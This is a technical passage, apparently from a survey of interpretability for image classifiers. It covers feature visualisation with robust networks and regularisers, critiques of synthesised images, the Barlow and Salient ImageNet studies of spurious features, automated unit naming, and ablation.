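During adversarial training, the attack may change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, or less than 0.01 per pixel value on average. If such a change could raise coordinate $k$ by a large amount $\Delta R_k$, it would change the score of each class $c$ by $w_{ck}\,\Delta R_k$, and the attack could use this to raise a wrong class above the right one. Training then has to reduce the differences between the coordinate's class weights or make the coordinate harder to move. If the coordinate becomes harder to move, only a large change to the image can raise it much, and large changes are more likely to be visible.

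Engstrom and colleagues describe the effect as a *prior*, a preference the trainer imposes in advance about what the network should learn. People ignore small changes to pixels, so a network trained to do the same should be more likely to use features that people can see. But training penalises changes in the loss, not in each coordinate, so a coordinate with nearly equal weights for all classes could remain fragile. Synthesis may also move the image more than sixty times as far as the attack did in training, and the training objective doesn't cover changes that large.

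Their representation-matching experiments help with the second gap. The search described earlier starts from a photograph $x_1$ and finds a change $\delta$ that minimises $\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$, where $x_2$ is the target image. It runs for 10,000 steps of size 1, and in robust networks the result resembles the target. To measure how much the image had to change, they repeated the search with limits on $\|\delta\|_2$. In ordinary networks, they could bring the image's vector close to the target's while staying near the source photograph. In robust networks, the vectors came close only when the limit was far larger than the 3 used in training. Even under tight limits, where the match was poor, some salient features of the target appeared in the picture.

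The method also recovered images unlike those used in training. The network in this test had learned only a restricted set of ImageNet classes, but starting from noise and matching the vector of a photograph from another class, or of a structured random pattern, still gave an image resembling the original. The researchers also matched weighted averages of two photographs' vectors, $\lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda)R(x_2)$, and the robust network gave plausible intermediate images. This search started from a double exposure of the two photographs, and the ordinary network gave something close to that.

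These results support the idea that a large move in the robust pooled space requires a visible change to the image, even far outside the training radius. They are less direct evidence about single coordinates, because matching a real photograph moves all 2,048 coordinates to values that occur together in real images, while activation maximisation pushes one coordinate as high as possible.

### The price in accuracy

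Robust training is expensive in accuracy. On full ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues report these results:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack (radius 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The robust network misclassifies about 42% of ordinary test images, compared with 24% for the ordinary network. The two must therefore have learned different things, so a clear picture from the robust network describes that network, not the ordinary one. This may be acceptable to a researcher who can choose which network to study. Someone who has to explain an ordinary network already in use has to constrain the synthesis instead of the training.

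### Regularising the image

Unrestrained gradient ascent in ordinary networks produces fine-grained noise, whose causes are only partly understood. *Feature Visualization* points to strided convolutions and pooling, which skip positions and so leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. ResNet-50 has several such layers, beginning with the first. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which fits the finding that robust networks show less of it.

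The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise $g(a(x)) - \lambda Q(x)$, where $Q$ is large for noisy images. A common choice of $Q$ is *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress edges, which are often part of what the unit responds to.

Another approach, *jitter*, shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, usually with small rotations and changes of scale. The search then looks for

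$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[g(a(\tau(x)))\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a random transformation. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's strides loses its effect when it moves by one pixel, while a picture of an eye keeps it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, rescale it by up to 5 per cent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8.

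They also changed the numbers that the optimiser adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ gives the strength and position of each. Instead of moving pixels, the optimiser moves the coefficients $z$ of these waves:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w),$$

where the weights $w$ boost the low frequencies. Every image is still available, so in principle the best image is the same as before. But the same-sized step now changes broad shapes more than fine grain, and the search tends to end at a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues also transform the colour channels so that they no longer vary together. They were unsure whether all this only speeds up the search or also acts as a restraint. Their images kept improving slowly with many more steps, which suggests a faster route, but the method reduced noise even with every other restraint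 switched off.

Ten years of work on regularisers began with small networks, and the resulting methods worked less well on newer ones. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, argue that these methods fail on modern architectures however many transformations one adds. They generated ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 class logits and averaged the strength of each frequency. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do, an excess they did not see with older networks such as VGG.

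### MACO

Their remedy, MACO, takes the high frequencies out of the optimiser's control. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $r$, the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[g\big(a(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big].$$

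Fel and colleagues chose this split because psychophysical experiments found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The constraint halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to tune a penalty weight $\lambda$. The only remaining transformations are a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image and added noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value. MACO also averages the pixel gradients over the whole run, without extra computation, and uses them to fade out parts of the image that the optimisation barely changed.

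| Source | What each step changes | Steps | Restraints on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | Pixels | 200 | Values from 0 to 1 |
| *Feature Visualization* | Fourier coefficients, decorrelated colours | 2,560 | Shifts, rescaling, rotation |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | Fourier coefficients | 1,000 | Shifts, rescaling, rotation |
| Fel and colleagues | Fourier phases | 256 | Natural magnitudes, crops, noise |

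To compare methods, Fel and colleagues generated 500 class images per network and tested them on six other classifiers. These classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's images from a later version of ResNet-50, and in 20 to 64 per cent of those made with the older Fourier method. People shown MACO's images also predicted the units' responses better. The classifier test works only for logits, because a pooled coordinate has no known correct class to recognise.

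Removing MACO's parts one at a time raised the logit on a vision transformer from 5.1 with the full method to 8.2 without the fading and the crops, and to 11.7 without the noise as well. The pictures became less like natural images at each of the last two steps. The images that excite the unit most are therefore less natural-looking, and a regulariser gives up some activation to make the image more legible.

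### Synthesis methods of 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the new image to reference images that activate the unit strongly, instead of maximising the unit. It adjusts the new image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the references. For each channel, the method sorts the activations of the new image and of the references by size, then penalises the squared differences between values of the same rank. If a channel is active at only three positions in the references, the method penalises an image filled with copies of that channel's pattern. This removes the reward for repetition that average pooling creates.

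For a unit inside the network, the references are the image patches with the highest pooled activation. *VITAL* weights the activations by their estimated relevance to the unit, so the image for a beak unit need not include the grass behind the bird. Görgün and colleagues applied the method to the channels in ResNet-50's penultimate layer most relevant to particular classes. They got stripes and fur texture for "zebra" and groups of fruit for "pineapple". They interpreted the groups as a sign of overfitting to the training photographs.

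The numerical comparison again uses class pictures. The table shows how often ResNet-50 itself recognised the intended class, and how often CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, did so.

| Method, applied to ResNet-50 | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| *VITAL* | 99.9% | 66.6% |
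| ImageNet photographs | not given | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics but makes pictures only for classes. The CLIP column gives the fairest comparison because none of the methods used CLIP to make its images. MACO's low score in the other column is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, in which unrelated classifiers recognised most of its pictures. The two groups used different versions of ResNet-50 and different image sizes, and either difference may explain the discrepancy. At the least, MACO's success seems to depend on the set-up.

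Görgün and colleagues also compared pooled vectors for five dog breeds. The vectors for real photographs formed five clusters. The vectors for the Fourier pictures of all five breeds formed a single group away from any photograph, while those for the *VITAL* pictures fell in the middle of the correct breeds' clusters. An image can evidently score highly for a class even when its pooled vector is unlike that of any real photograph of the class.

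Other recent work uses learned priors, which restrict the search to images that are realistic according to a separate generative network. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until the image generator Stable Diffusion produces pictures that activate the chosen neurons. *SALVE* (2025) still uses older tools, combining total variation, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations to visualise learned directions. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the same kind of optimisation to features inside image generators, optimising the generator's compressed image code instead of pixels.

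### What the prior adds to the picture

The objection to all these restraints is that they add something to the picture that did not come from the network. Engstrom and colleagues argue that once a regulariser contains information about what images should look like, its effect is difficult to separate from the network's. They also argue that regularisation does not work well enough. They point to the unreadable pooled-layer pictures from GoogLeNet and to regularised pictures from the penultimate layer of VGG16, which looked better than unregularised ones but far less clear than those from the robust network.

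*Feature Visualization* orders the options by how strongly they constrain the search. With no constraint, the search finds adversarial noise, and with a very strong learned prior it becomes similar to searching a dataset, with the same risk of showing things that merely accompany the cause of the activation. Fel and colleagues reject generative priors for this reason and present MACO as an alternative with minimal assumptions. But they concede that an image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, which MACO doesn't allow.

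A short derivation makes the disagreement more precise. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a different group from the one that introduced class activation maps, point out that maximising $s(x) - \lambda Q(x)$, with $s$ the unit's activation, is the same as finding the most probable image under

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{s(x)}\,e^{-\lambda Q(x)}.$$

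The second factor has the form of a prior over images. A total-variation penalty, for instance, assigns higher probability to smooth images. On this view, every regularised method contains a prior, even if nobody has stated it, so it is useful to ask how well that prior describes real images.

The derivation also exposes a problem with looking for the most probable image, which in a high-dimensional space can be quite unlike a typical sample. For example, if 150,528 pixel values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable image is zero everywhere, but almost every sample lies at a distance of about 388 from it.

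Zhou and colleagues therefore draw samples instead. They look for the distribution closest to natural images among those whose average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

$$q_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p$ describes natural images and a larger $\beta$ favours stronger activation. In practice, a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise in many small steps, stands in for $p$. At each step their method predicts the finished image, computes the unit's activation on it and nudges the sample towards a higher value. On 100 learned features of a recent vision network, the pictures reached about the same activation as MACO's (16.2 against 16.5) and scored higher on automatic measures of image quality and in blind ratings.

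The quality scores were likely to favour the diffusion model because it was trained to make good-looking images. The matched activation levels are stronger evidence, because they show that the realism did not reduce the response much. However, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. Görgün and colleagues also warn that diffusion models could introduce their own artefacts.

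The dispute also applies to adversarial training, which is a prior that acts on the weights. Images of an adversarially trained network need no regulariser and reflect only that network, but it is a different network from the ordinary one. A regulariser leaves the network unchanged, but the image then depends on both the network and the regulariser. Neither method produces a readable image of an ordinary network without a prior. Varying the seed and the regulariser provides a partial check. If stripes appear for a coordinate from several seeds and under both a total-variation penalty and MACO, the regulariser probably did not cause them. Smooth colours that appear only under total variation are less trustworthy.

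### Do synthetic images explain responses to photographs?

A more basic doubt is whether even a clear synthesised image affects the network the way a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on images synthesised for Inception V1's classes using the method of *Feature Visualization*. If the image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

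The measure of similarity was the rank correlation between two images' activations in a given layer, scaled so that 1 was the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 the average for photographs of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, synthesised pictures scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class. In those layers, a picture for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result.

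Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that some difference is to be expected for low-level features, since a collage of cat faces without a background has different edges and textures from a photograph. But they also found a mismatch in layers that respond to parts of objects, where the network should process a good synthetic picture of a cat much as it processes a photograph of one. The finding is strong for the case they tested, which was class scores in one ordinary network with one method of synthesis, but it does not settle whether the same is true of pooled coordinates or robust networks.

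They also proved a more general result. Let $f$ be a unit's response, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose a perfect visualisation gives the images with the lowest and highest responses, together with those two values, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. Someone who knows only this can guess the midpoint of the two values for every new image and never be wrong by more than $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some image.

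For example, two units could both respond most strongly to the same picture of a dog's face, while one of them also reaches 90 per cent of its maximum for cars. Maximisation would return the same dog for both. Knowing that $f$ is a trained neural network does not change this. Predicting a unit's responses to other images requires much stronger assumptions, such as a known, small limit on how fast the response changes as the image changes. Adversarial training encourages slower change but does not supply such a limit.

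The theorem describes the worst case, and researchers usually have more evidence than two extreme images. They can start from many seeds, look at several local maxima and search a dataset for moderate responses. The theorem does rule out treating one maximal image as a description of everything the unit does. Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

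*Feature Visualization* had already conceded part of the point, stating that the technique by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and treating it as one tool among several. Later methods also partly address the critique. *VITAL* matches the activations of real images in intermediate layers, so it should do better on a test that compares such activations, although passing would mean less because the test resembles the method's own objective. The sampling method of Zhou and colleagues replaces the single maximum with many images at a chosen level of activation. This gives information that the theorem's two extremes leave out, but no guarantee for images unlike the samples.

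Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside dataset images. If the image synthesised for a pooled coordinate is full of stripes, that is a reason to suspect that the coordinate responds to stripes. Confirming this requires showing that striped photographs raise $R_k$ and that similar photographs without stripes do not.

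## Reading a single unit

A synthesised image can suggest what a coordinate responds to, and photographs help narrow the suggestion down to a description. Singla and colleagues used both in Barlow, a method for finding when an image classifier fails. Barlow sorts the classifier's errors by the pooled coordinates of a separate, robust ResNet-50. The sorting is useful only if somebody can work out what those coordinates respond to, so for each coordinate the analyst sees the six photographs with the highest values, along with a heatmap and a feature attack for each photograph.

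### Top images, heatmaps and feature attacks

The photographs that produce a unit's highest activations usually have several things in common. For one coordinate of the robust network, these photographs left it unclear whether the sky, the water or the ground caused the activation.

A heatmap shows where in each photograph the channel was active. Barlow rescales the 49 values of the final feature map $A_k$ to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and lays it on top, with the highest values in red. In this example the red regions lay on the ground, which ruled out sky and water. Because of the rescaling, the most active cell gets the value 1 in every photograph, whether its activation was 9 or 0.1. The heatmap therefore doesn't show how strongly the channel responded, and an analyst comparing photographs also needs the values of $R_k$.

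Heatmaps can also highlight different things in different photographs. For a coordinate whose top photographs showed monkeys, they highlighted the body in one, the tail in another and the face in a third. A feature attack can help because it starts from the photograph and changes the pixels to raise the coordinate. Barlow takes 500 steps of size 1, compared with 200 for Engstrom and colleagues. The attack amplified the monkeys' limbs and tails, so Singla and colleagues interpreted the coordinate as representing those. In a similar case from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the attack strengthened the wires.

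An attack shows what would raise the coordinate further, which may differ from what raised it in the original photograph. If a channel responds a little to grass and much more to wires, an attack on a photograph of a lawn could add wires. The heatmap is a useful check because it comes from the unaltered photograph. When the attack strengthens something already present in the heatmap's red region, both aids support the same description.

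### Coordinate 1456 and the purse buckle

In Barlow's main example, the classifier being analysed, an ordinary ResNet-50, misclassified 30.85 per cent of the ImageNet training images labelled "purse". Singla and colleagues used training images because each class has about 1,300 of them and only 50 validation images. They then fitted a decision tree with a single split to find the coordinate and threshold that best separated the errors from the correct answers.

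The tree chose coordinate 1456 of the robust network. Its heatmaps and feature attacks both pointed to the buckle. Among purse images where the coordinate fell below 0.3641, the ordinary network's error rate was 41.79 per cent, and these images accounted for 64.09 per cent of all its errors on purses. The published figures also give the size of the group:

$$\frac{0.3085 \times 0.6409}{0.4179} \approx 0.47.$$

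About 47 per cent of purse images fell below the threshold. For the rest, the error rate works out at about 21 per cent, half as high. Singla and colleagues looked at randomly selected errors from the group below the threshold and saw no buckle in any of them, as expected from the description.

They found similar splits for other classes. In the table, the last column follows from their figures by the same arithmetic.

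| Class | Coordinate and description | Error rate, all images | Below threshold | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | 1456, buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Monastery | 995, greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Tiger cat | 544, close-up of a face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 36.9% |
| Hog | 1611, pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 11.5% |
| Baseball | 1081, stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 0.5% |

Singla and colleagues stress that these splits are correlations. A purse without a buckle may also be softer, smaller or unusually shaped, and any of those could cause the error. To show that the buckle itself matters, one would have to remove it from a photograph without changing the rest of the purse.

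### The Barlow user studies

To test whether other people could interpret the coordinates, Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 visualisations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 312 workers gave 5,971 answers, about five per visualisation. In each answer, a worker described a coordinate in at most three words and again in at most fifteen, then rated how easy it was to understand and how confident they were. Both ratings averaged above 3 for more than 800 of the visualisations.

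Asked also which aid was most useful, the workers chose heatmaps in 43.18 per cent of answers, feature attacks in 17.67 per cent, both in 32.14 per cent and neither in 7 per cent. For fewer than 1 per cent of the visualisations, a majority of workers found both aids useless.

These are preferences, and the coordinates have no known correct descriptions, so the study can't show whether heatmaps led workers to better descriptions. Singla and colleagues compared the workers' descriptions with one another, using a score based on word meanings that is 1 for perfect agreement. They list a coordinate linked to scuba divers among those that workers found easy, but its short descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face", with an agreement score of 0. A coordinate linked to greenhouses scored 0.41, with descriptions such as "plant" and "leafy greens".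 Agreement was higher for longer descriptions and for photographs with few, prominent objects.

In a second study, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each used Barlow to examine errors on two groups of images. All 14 could describe the coordinates for at least one group, and ten could do so for both, but the first group always came from a set that crowd workers had found easy. The four who failed on one group said that some coordinates seemed to combine several things, such as sky and wires, and that for others it was hard to see how a photograph's appearance related to the coordinate's value. In such cases the practitioners wanted more than the five examples provided.

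### From five images to 65

Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to decide whether a highlighted attribute was part of the main object, a separate object or background, which is a simpler task than describing it. They took 232 ImageNet classes and, for each, the five coordinates that contributed most to its score in a robust ResNet-50, giving 1,160 class–coordinate pairs. Five workers judged each pair. They saw the five photographs that most strongly activated the coordinate, out of those the network had assigned to the class, with heatmaps and feature attacks. They also saw a definition of the class and three example photographs.

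A class-coordinate pair counted as *spurious* if most workers chose a separate object or the background, and otherwise as *core*. Workers judged 160 pairs spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five coordinates were spurious. A coordinate's label depends on the class it is paired with. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of coordinate 595, which responds to flowers and is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

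Five photographs are not much evidence, so Singla and Feizi tested whether the attribute persisted further down the ranking. For each spurious pair, they took the 65 training images of the class with the highest values, about 5 per cent of the class. New workers compared the heatmaps of the top five of these 65 images with those of the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 pairs, or 95 per cent, most workers thought both sets highlighted the same attribute. The result covers only spurious pairs and only about the top 5 per cent of images in each class.

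A larger study gave a less favourable result for spurious pairs. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the annotations to all 1,000 classes, and workers judged 630 of the 5,000 pairs spurious. To check the 260 highest-ranked images for each pair, a fifth of the class, they showed workers the five lowest of these and ten others chosen at random from the 260. Workers found the same attribute throughout for 96.48 per cent of core pairs and 86.83 per cent of spurious ones.

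### Robust coordinates and the ordinary network

Barlow and Salient ImageNet take their coordinates from a robust network, but the errors to be explained usually come from an ordinary one. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates are then attributes of the data, which the ordinary network need not use. The two networks can differ a lot, even on the same purse images. The robust ResNet-50 misclassified 72.77 per cent of them, and the best single split for its errors was on coordinate 486, which Singla and colleagues described as strings. Barlow can show that the ordinary network fails more often on purses without a visible buckle, but not that this network contains a buckle detector.

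Singla and Feizi tested the ordinary network more directly. They used the rescaled feature map of a robust coordinate as a mask $m$ and added random noise $z$ to each photograph $x$ in proportion to it:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

Regions where the mask is near 1 receive noise of strength $\sigma$, and regions where it is near 0 hardly change. At $\sigma = 0.25$ a person can still see what the photograph shows. On photographs of drakes (male ducks), an ordinary ResNet-50 was 95.4 per cent accurate. Noise in regions that workers had judged spurious, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points for each coordinate. Noise in core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

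The ordinary network evidently depends on those regions. But the noise affects everything inside a region, so the test does not isolate the water attribute. Larger masks also add more noise, although Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they kept the amount of noise equal.

Wang and colleagues used no noise. They ranked the photographs in each class by their values on the class's spurious coordinates, then compared each network's accuracy on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs. All 89 networks they tested did worse overall on photographs with low values. This is good evidence that the attributes found with one robust network also matter for others, or at least accompany something that does. Otters on land, for instance, may be harder to classify for reasons other than the missing water.

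### Weak and moderate activations

Low-ranking photographs also help to interpret the coordinate. If its top photographs show otters in rippling water, it might respond to fur, to water or to otters in general. Wang and colleagues found otters on land among the lowest-ranking otter photographs. Since otters appear at both ends, the animal alone cannot explain the difference in ranking, and the presence of water is a good candidate.

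The photographs at the two ends still differ in many other ways. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each top photograph with the most similar photograph that activates the unit less than average. A network such as CLIP measures the similarity. In the paper's example, the top photographs for a unit show cats in cartons, and the matched photographs show cats without cartons. The unit responds only weakly to the matched photographs, so "carton" describes it better than "cat".

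Examining only a unit's highest and lowest values can still miss what it responds to in between. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, divided each unit's range into eight equal intervals and counted which ImageNet classes fell into each. Unit 140 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 responded to birds throughout its range, although the kinds of bird changed. Unit 136 responded to snow and skiing at the top of its range but to dogs and similar animals lower down, so someone who looked only at its top photographs would call it a snow unit.

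A unit can respond to several kinds of image even near the top of its range. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) showed this for the "grocery store" class of an earlier network, whose unit has to respond both to rows of produce and to storefronts. Nguyen and colleagues grouped the class's training photographs into ten clusters, averaged 15 photographs near the centre of each cluster and started activation maximisation from each average. This gave a separate picture for each kind of image instead of one that mixed them. For hidden units, they clustered the 1,000 images that activated the unit most strongly, out of 50,000 validation images. This is far more than the usual handful, but it still leaves out the 98 per cent of images that activated the unit less.

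### Network Dissection

Reading all 2,048 coordinates by hand is slow, and researchers have long tried to automate it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did so by treating each channel as if it outlined some object. The probe images came from Broden, a collection where people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours.

The method first runs every probe image through the network and records the channel's activation at each position. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed. Each feature map is enlarged to the size of its image, and the pixels above the threshold form a mask $M_k(x)$. For each concept $c$, with $L_c(x)$ the pixels that people marked, the score is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together:

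$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". A channel gets the name of its highest-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and otherwise gets no name.

This cut-off is low, since two masks of equal size reach 0.04 when they share just under 8 per cent of their area. But a channel can miss it for a concept that covers a large area, even if the channel never responds to anything else. If the channel's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the area under comparison and the concept covers 20 per cent, the score can't exceed 0.005/0.2, or 0.025. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of named channels but not the ranking of networks.

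Raters also checked the names. For each channel in an AlexNet trained on scenes, they looked at 15 strongly activating images and decided whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 82 per cent of the human names but 37 per cent of the automatic ones, partly because the method can only name concepts that people have labelled in the probe images, and Broden had few suitable labels for simple patterns.

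### Names from language models

Later methods removed the need for marked pixels. MILAN (2022) trained a captioning network on human-written descriptions of sets of image regions, so it could produce free-form phrases. CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs only a list of words and unlabelled images. As *From Colors to Classes* (2025) explains, CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to measure how well each word fits each image and records the unit's activation on the same images. It then chooses the word whose pattern of scores best matches the unit's strongest activations. This always yields a word, even when none fits well, so *From Colors to Classes* discards names with low match scores.

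MAIA (2024) gives a vision-language model tools to select example images, generate new ones and edit them. The model can then test a description of a unit as well as propose one.

Two methods from 2026 try to correct weaknesses in this line of work. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten ImageNet class names for a unit, the five highest-scoring and five random ones. A language model uses the names and their scores to propose a new name. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the new name's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader term for the best three names. In one case, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly, and the language model then proposed "physical exercise".

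Zaigrajew and colleagues tested *LINE* on 100 pooled units of ResNet-50. The first measure in the table is the chance that a picture generated for the name activates the unit more than a control image does. The second is the correlation between the unit's activation on each image in a set and SigLIP's estimate of how well the name fits that image. SigLIP is a network similar to CLIP.

| Method | Generated pictures against controls | Correlation with fit |
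|---|---|---|
| *LINE* | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 |

The first column favours *LINE* because the method chooses names by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit, and is then tested on generated pictures. Every method looks worse in the second column. A name can identify images that strongly activate a unit and still be almost useless for predicting its value on an ordinary image. Describe-and-Dissect, an earlier method that summarises captions of top images, had the highest correlation for a ResNet-50 trained on scenes.

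Bouanani and colleagues build their matched photographs into the naming itself. Suppose $\phi(x^+)$ is the CLIP vector of a top photograph and $\phi(x^-)$ that of its weakly activating match, both of length 1. They remove what the two have in common:

$$v = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-).$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ subtracts nothing, and setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the whole shared component. Bouanani and colleagues add up these vectors over many pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and choose the word whose CLIP vector best matches the total. In the carton example, this weakens "cat" and leaves "carton". The subtraction can also remove part of the right answer if the CLIP vectors for cats and cartons are close together, so they keep $\gamma$ adjustable. They report that the resulting names are more specific and accurate than those from methods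 that use top photographs alone.

### Switching a unit off

All these methods describe what raises a unit's value. To find out how the unit affects the network's output, researchers *ablate* it, replacing its activation with a fixed value, often zero, and measure how the output changes. In the pooled layer, the effect on the scores can be calculated from the fixed class weights. Setting coordinate $k$ to zero changes the score for class $c$ by $-w_{ck}R_k(x)$. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on how close the other scores are.

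Oikarinen and Weng ablated every channel of ResNet-50, one at a time, and measured the change in accuracy and loss on 50,000 validation images. They then calculated how much of each channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most. These are the averages for the last group of layers:

| Images included, by activation | Share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.3% |
| Top 100 | 2.0% |
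| Top 10 per cent | 39.4% |
| Top half | 84.6% |

The top 100 images account for only 2 per cent of a channel's effect. Each contributes about ten times as much as an average image, so it makes sense to look at them first. But MILAN describes only the top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect the top 100, so even a perfect description of those images could miss most of what the channel does.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

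$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$. They fit the weights to the unit's whole range. For a snow unit, the sum might begin with snowmobile, ski and sled, and could also include a smaller weight for dogs.

Such a description predicts a value for every image, so they could also test it by ablation. They replaced a channel's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A score of 1 means the prediction does as well as the real activations, and 0 means it does no better than always using the channel's mean. The same test works for one-word names, using the probability of the named concept as the prediction.

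| Description of ResNet-50 units | Correlation with real activations | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, from class labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Weighted concepts, from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums are clearly better, although one version has an advantage because a different SigLIP network made the test predictions. The ranking held when Oikarinen and Weng used another kind of network for those predictions. Even the best ablation score is close to zero, so none of these descriptions can replace the unit.

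The replacement value also affects the result. Suppose a coordinate averages 0.4 over all images but is 0.5 for one photograph, and its weight for "purse" is 2 higher than its weight for "backpack". Setting the coordinate to zero lowers the purse score by 1 relative to the backpack score, whereas setting it to its mean lowers it by only 0.2. The first figure includes the effect of the coordinate's usual level. The second measures only the effect of this photograph's difference from the mean, so it is a better guide to whether the buckle helped.

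Ablating a coordinate in a robust network shows only how that network uses it. Coordinate 1456 has no counterpart to ablate in the ordinary ResNet-50, so the purse case needs a test that changes the photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues use such a test to check the names that *LINE* gives to units. They use an image generator to remove the named object from a photograph and measure how far the unit's activation falls. The same kind of edit could show whether removing a buckle makes the ordinary network misclassify a purse.

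### Different probe images, different names

A description also depends on which images the analyst searched. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection twice to the same scene classifier, a ResNet-18. One run used 19,733 images from ADE20k and the other used 10,103 from Pascal, both parts of Broden. Of the 123 units they named, 60 got very different names in the two runs.

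| Unit | Name from ADE20k (score) | Name from Pascal (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | television (0.086) |

The first two disagreements are mild, since planes stand on runways, but the others are not. Every name in the table passed the 0.04 cut-off. Some units may respond to both of the things they are named after, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the name from one set usually scored below 0.04 on the other, so units with two equally good names don't explain most of the disagreements.

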